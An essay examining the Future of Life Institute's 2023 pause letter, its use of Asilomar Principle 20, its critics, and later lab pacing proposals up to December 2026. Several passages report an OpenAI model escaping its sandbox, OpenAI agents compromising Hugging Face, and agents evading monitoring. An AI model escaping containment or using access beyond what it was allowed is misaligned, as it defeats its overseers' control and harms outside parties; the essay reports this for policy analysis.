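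The charge of industry control fits the Principles better than it fits the letter. Leading figures from the big AI companies helped write the Principles, which no one could enforce, and the lack of enforcement probably suited their employers. In the 2023 letter, however, FLI asked for new regulators and legal liability, and for a government moratorium if the labs would not stop by themselves. Blue and Hogan concede that a pause conflicts with the industry's pursuit of profit.

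They are unusual among the letter's critics in discussing the Principles at all. Reuters' report on the researchers who objected to the letter doesn't mention the Principles, nor does Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, although it quotes from the same paragraph of the letter. This is understandable, because critics who thought that FLI had exaggerated the power of GPT-4 had no need to deny that people should manage important technology carefully. The quotation supported the one step in FLI's argument that hardly anyone disputed, so it did little to help FLI in the debate that followed.

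### A standard from FLI's own conference

Since the letter doesn't mention FLI's part in producing the Principles, readers could easily have assumed that they came from an independent body.

In FLI's defence, it has been open about its role elsewhere, and describes the Principles on its page as "coordinated by FLI". Other people also revised and endorsed them. An organisation may reasonably quote a text that thousands have signed, even if it wrote the first draft.

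A bigger problem is that the two documents share some of their most prominent supporters. Musk helped to pay for the 2017 conference and signed both the Principles and the letter. Stuart Russell, who sat on the conference's scientific organising committee, and Yoshua Bengio, who spoke there, also signed the Principles. In 2023 they both advised FLI on the letter and then signed it. A reader who treats the support for the Principles and the signatures on the letter as separate endorsements is partly counting the same people twice.

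### The longtermism objection

Some critics objected more to the outlook of the organisation behind the document than to the document itself. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies existential risk, associates FLI with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should count heavily, or most, in deciding what to do now. Torres told Popular Science that longtermists had presented artificial general intelligence as a "messianic thing that's going to save humanity". In Torres's account, billionaires believed them, companies began building what they thought were early versions of it, and now the same people were "freaking out that progress is moving too quickly". Torres also complained that FLI's letter "says nothing about social justice" and leaves out harm already caused by companies like OpenAI, such as the low pay of ChatGPT's content reviewers.

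The 2017 guest list partly supports the historical part of this argument. Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill, two of longtermism's best-known philosophers, attended with the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, and Musk had given money to both FLI and OpenAI. Those connections show that the two circles overlapped, but not that longtermist ideas caused the race, which had obvious commercial causes as well. Even if Torres is right about the cause, people who helped start the race may be correct that it has become dangerous, and may have a stronger duty than others to say so.

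In its published answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute didn't address the charge of longtermism by name, but it said that present harms, including discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers and the environment, were "deeply concerning", and that dealing with them and with more powerful AI were "not mutually exclusive". It pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and the US government's AI risk management framework. This answers the accusation of indifference fairly well, but the letter, which is what Torres was criticising, gave these harms much less space.

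Principle 20 doesn't depend on longtermism. Anyone who thinks advanced AI could badly hurt people alive today has enough reason to want careful planning, whatever they believe about the distant future. Longtermism may help explain why FLI considers the subject so urgent and why its conference gave so much time to superintelligence, but that isn't evidence against the principle.

### The cited researchers and Tegmark's rule

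FLI's use of academic papers in the same paragraph started a separate argument about borrowed authority. Margaret Mitchell and Shiri Dori-Hacohen both objected to FLI's use of their work. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and asserted priorities that benefited FLI's supporters. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whom FLI had also cited, stood by the letter and said it was sensible to consider "black swan" events, which seem unlikely but would be disastrous.

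Max Tegmark replied that citing researchers implies their support only for the sentence the citation is attached to. This defense works better for some of the cited researchers than for others. The sentence is about the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence", and Hendrycks did not object to it. But *Stochastic Parrots* is about harms from language models that its authors don't consider intelligent, such as damage to the information ecosystem and the concentration of power. Bender stressed that none of the paper's concerns was about AI being too powerful. By Tegmark's own rule, FLI should not have cited the paper there.

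The quotation from Principle 20 easily passes the same test, because FLI reproduced the exact words that people had signed. But the test also limits what FLI can claim from their signatures. The people who endorsed Principle 20 in 2017 did not endorse a pause, or the letter's next sentence, in which FLI says that the necessary planning is not happening. They could not have endorsed that sentence, since it describes the labs' behaviour in 2023.

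Hassabis, for example, signed the Principles in 2017, did not sign the pause letter, and two months later signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023). These choices are consistent, because someone can believe that AI might be catastrophic and requires great care, and still believe that his own company is taking enough care or that a pause is the wrong remedy. FLI had to rely on the letter's own signatories for support on those two points, and Struckman and Kupiec found that even some of them had serious reservations about the letter.

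## Does the standard in the Principles support a six-month pause?

A lab could accept Principle 20 and still reject the pause, because FLI needed several more claims to get from one to the other. Written out in full, its argument is:

1. People should plan for and manage advanced AI with care in proportion to the change it could bring.
2. The labs' care falls short of that.
3. A pause in training would close the gap, or at least narrow it.
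4. The pause should last at least six months and cover systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Only the statement about proportion comes from Principle 20. FLI's claim that the labs fell short is about their conduct, and it was probably right about some releases in early 2023. The claims about the pause are policy claims that FLI had to defend separately.

### Would a pause have closed the gap?

If a lab takes too little care for the stakes, it can take more care or stop raising the stakes until its care catches up. Principle 20 doesn't favour either course. To derive a pause from it, FLI also had to show that labs could not increase their care fast enough while training continued. The labs had an obvious alternative in 2023, which was to hire many more alignment researchers without pausing training. Struckman and Kupiec cite an estimate in TIME that only 80 to 120 people in the world worked full-time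 on alignment, while thousands of engineers worked on making AI more capable.

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, took roughly this view in an online conversation with Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, soon after the letter came out. He thought "doubling down on AI safety" was more constructive than "a blanket pause". He suggested more safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding, most of which FLI had asked for too. Ng also argued that a delay would do harm, because a better model than GPT-4 would help people in education and healthcare. Principle 20 offers no way to weigh that harm against the danger.

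The Future of Life Institute's best reply concerns competition. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) says the institute believed that the labs would like a pause themselves but might feel pressure to keep training, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. If so, a lab can't simply decide to be more careful on its own, because its rivals will use the time to overtake it. This is a good argument for joint action, but the labs could also have agreed on common safety tests and kept training.

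Ng drew the opposite conclusion from the same competition. He didn't think asking labs to slow down was "practical or implementable", and he thought a law forcing them to would be even worse, since governments would be holding back a technology they didn't fully understand. He was right that the labs would not agree to stop in 2023. But *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting the next month, Sam Altman raised the idea of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. A lab can evidently stop when it is alarmed enough, but getting all of them to stop together before anything has gone wrong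 is much harder.

LeCun objected to slowing research at all, which he called "a new wave of obscurantism". He wanted governments to regulate AI products that reach the public, as they do drugs and aircraft, but not research and development. This is a weaker objection to the letter than it seems, because FLI had exempted AI research in general, and LeCun himself said in the same conversation that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development. They still disagreed about when to intervene, and here the 2026 incident supports FLI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule covering only products on public sale would not have applied to those agents.

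LeCun also considered it premature to discuss how to make human-level AI safe, comparing it to designing seatbelts for a car that doesn't exist. He expected future systems to have a different design from GPT-4's and to be much easier to control. This is an objection to Principle 20 as well as to the pause, since planning for advanced AI means starting before it arrives. His forecast of a different design has held up poorly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), explains in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the intelligence of current models still comes from training them to predict a very large body of text, which is how GPT-4 began. People who worked on the safety of language models in 2023 were therefore working on the right kind of system.

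### The 1975 precedent

FLI cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent for a pause. Biologists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because the experiments might be dangerous. At the conference, scientists and government experts ruled out certain experiments and drew up safety rules for others. FLI said this led to "huge progress in biotechnology", and that stepping back can build public trust and speed up later work.

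Ng thought the 1975 rules were a good idea but a bad analogy for AI. Biologists were then doing research on monkey viruses, for example, and could have created a disease that escaped and infected people. He saw no "realistic risk of AI escape", because an AI would have to outsmart billions of people who didn't want it to harm them. He considered that implausible for decades, or perhaps centuries. He added that governments could switch off a harmful AI, unlike a pathogen, by making companies shut down their servers.

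The first argument is hard to maintain after 2026. To escape, OpenAI's agents only had to get past one company's containment, not outsmart billions of people. Their escape was much closer to the laboratory accident that worried biologists in 1975 than to the takeover Ng had in mind. His point about servers has held up better. Axios reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described how it might fail if "self-sovereign" agents earn money and buy their own computing power, but so far this is only a scenario.

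FLI's precedent has another weakness, which Ng didn't mention. The biologists who called for the moratorium in 1974 gave it no fixed length. They asked colleagues to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them, and most of the work went ahead once the conference had agreed on containment measures. Their example supports a halt that ends when certain conditions are met, but gives little support for one that lasts six months. Most of the biologists were also academics with nothing to sell, so they had far less to lose by stopping than OpenAI or Google would have had.

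### Why six months?

The letter doesn't explain why the pause should last six months. In its FAQ, FLI says six months is "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'", in response to fears that a pause would help other countries. But six months is also a short time for the work FLI wanted done. FLI acknowledged that it expected the governance measures to take longer, which left the pause itself to produce the labs' shared safety protocols and the political will for those measures.

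Stuart Russell gave a different reason in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*. He said a pause was needed to let regulation "catch up", because AI was moving fast and governments tend to move slowly. This is a sensible reason to pause, but the pause would have to last until the regulation existed. The European Parliament was already working on its AI Act when FLI published the letter, and it took another year to pass it.

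Even people who thought AI might destroy the world were unenthusiastic about six months. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised a debate among them, held later in 2023, in *Pause For Thought*. Many of the participants had signed the letter, but he reports that the organisers could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause. He gives several reasons:

- Most people expected the labs to need more than six months of preparation before their next big training run, so the pause might change nothing.
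- Computer hardware would keep improving during the pause. Once it ended, labs could make a single large jump in capability, with less chance to find problems in weaker systems along the way. This is known as a "compute overhang".
- The companies that cared most about safety would be the most likely to comply, and would lose ground to the others.

The first reason applies to OpenAI, which said it was not training GPT-5 when the letter appeared. The overhang is a weaker objection to a six-month pause, because hardware improves only a limited amount in that time. FLI was right that rivals could not catch up completely, but losing part of a lead is still a disadvantage.

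Some people in the debate preferred to pause later, just before anyone built a dangerous system. Alignment researchers would then have more advanced models to study, so each month of the pause would be more useful. But nobody may recognise that moment when it comes. In *The Pause Letter*, a review written one year on, FLI's Anthony Aguirre (2024) criticised companies that experiment until their experiments become "manifestly dangerous" and only then consider stopping. He compared this to braking with the front wheels "already over a cliff edge". OpenAI's pause in 2026 fit this pattern because it began after the model had escaped.

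Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, refused to sign the letter because it asked for too little. In an article for TIME that week, he argued that building such an AI with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, and called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium. *Pause For Thought* quotes his advice that governments "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce the moratorium.

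Ng thought six months was pointless for the opposite reason. He said it was hard to see what a six-month pause would do if human-level AI was 50 years away. Both men could apply Principle 20 consistently and reach answers as different as no pause and an indefinite one, because they estimated the stakes so differently.

### Why GPT-4?

FLI based its threshold on compute, which it called a good proxy for a model's power. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that anyone could contain AI this way. In AI Snake Oil, they argued that language models are vastly cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, that the cost was falling quickly, and that the know-how was already widespread. Their example was a compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model, which they put in the same class as GPT-3. It was only 4 gigabytes and ran on a 2020 MacBook Air.

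That example shows that nobody could have recalled the models already in circulation, but FLI didn't ask for a recall. It wanted a temporary pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and very few companies could afford to train those. The containment argument is much stronger against the indefinite moratorium that Yudkowsky wanted. As training methods and computers improve, people will eventually be able to train powerful models on ordinary machines, so a government enforcing a permanent ban would have to restrict those machines too.

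Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that bigger models were no longer the main source of new capabilities, which was a more serious problem for the threshold. Figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 largely support this claim. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they show little difference in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from the shift to models that reason before they answer. Others shared FLI's assumption. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments in the United States, Europe, Britain and China were still basing their rules largely on the scale of pretraining. A limit based on pretraining scale might have worked for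 six months in 2023, but a longer one would have missed much of what made later models powerful.

### What the early signatories wanted

The early signatories who answered Struckman and Kupiec mostly signed for reasons other than hope of a pause. All of them thought AI was developing too fast. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Moshe Vardi disagreed with the text in several respects but valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but expected the famous names on the list to attract attention.

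A few people wanted more than the six-month pause FLI called for. James Koppel, who works on software quality, thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, and said that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to.

The sample is too small to settle this, but it suggests that the signatures are better evidence for the complaint in the letter's first paragraph than for the six-month pause. FLI had said that it hoped to build political will, and these signatories shared that hope.

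### From a fixed term to conditions

The labs did not pause in 2023, and a year later Aguirre wrote that "if anything they have sped up." He was more positive about governments. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the letter, because ChatGPT had also given governments plenty of reasons to act. Aguirre concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety "from the outside".

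In October 2025 FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence, which has no six-month term and doesn't mention GPT-4. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It fits the Principles better than the 2023 letter did. The ban would last until the necessary care was in place, and the demand for public support resembles Principle 23, on developing superintelligence only for widely shared ideals. But FLI still did not say who would decide that scientists agreed.

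The labs have since moved towards conditions too. Early in 2023, OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. FLI quoted this in the pause letter and replied, "That point is now." OpenAI did not propose such an agreement at the time. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Pachocki and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were among them. In September, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The same month, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for shared standards on when development should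 slow or stop.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI had talked in 2023 of limiting what goes into a model, but the new proposal would limit its output.

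Altman and Brockman also gave the argument about competition that FLI had made in its FAQ. They wanted shared rules so that cautious labs would not fall behind, and said that OpenAI's own pause in training and testing, which they dated to September, had come "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI has accepted the principle of a limit "at some point", but has still not given a date or a number for the first one. Altman and Brockman also did not say who would check that labs respected the limit, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

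Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December. He offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own pretraining results, but saw three drawbacks in using them as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets them out:

- Pretraining scores leave out progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining score, but on Anthropic's index of overall capability they get 127 and 142.5. A limit would even have stopped GPT-4.5, at 137, before the more capable o3, at 149.
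- A lab could change its training so that the score looked worse while the model stayed just as strong.
- Labs might put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, examined what would happen if labs agreed not to train models with better perplexity for at least the next few months. This proposal is very close to FLI's 2023 pause but uses a different measure. They concluded that it would be good but less good than other ways of slowing down, and they shared Kaplan's worry that labs could game it.

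Alongside pretraining, Kaplan wants to track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the measure in these proposals closest to the standard in Principle 20, because it bears directly on whether people's control over a model is keeping up with its power.
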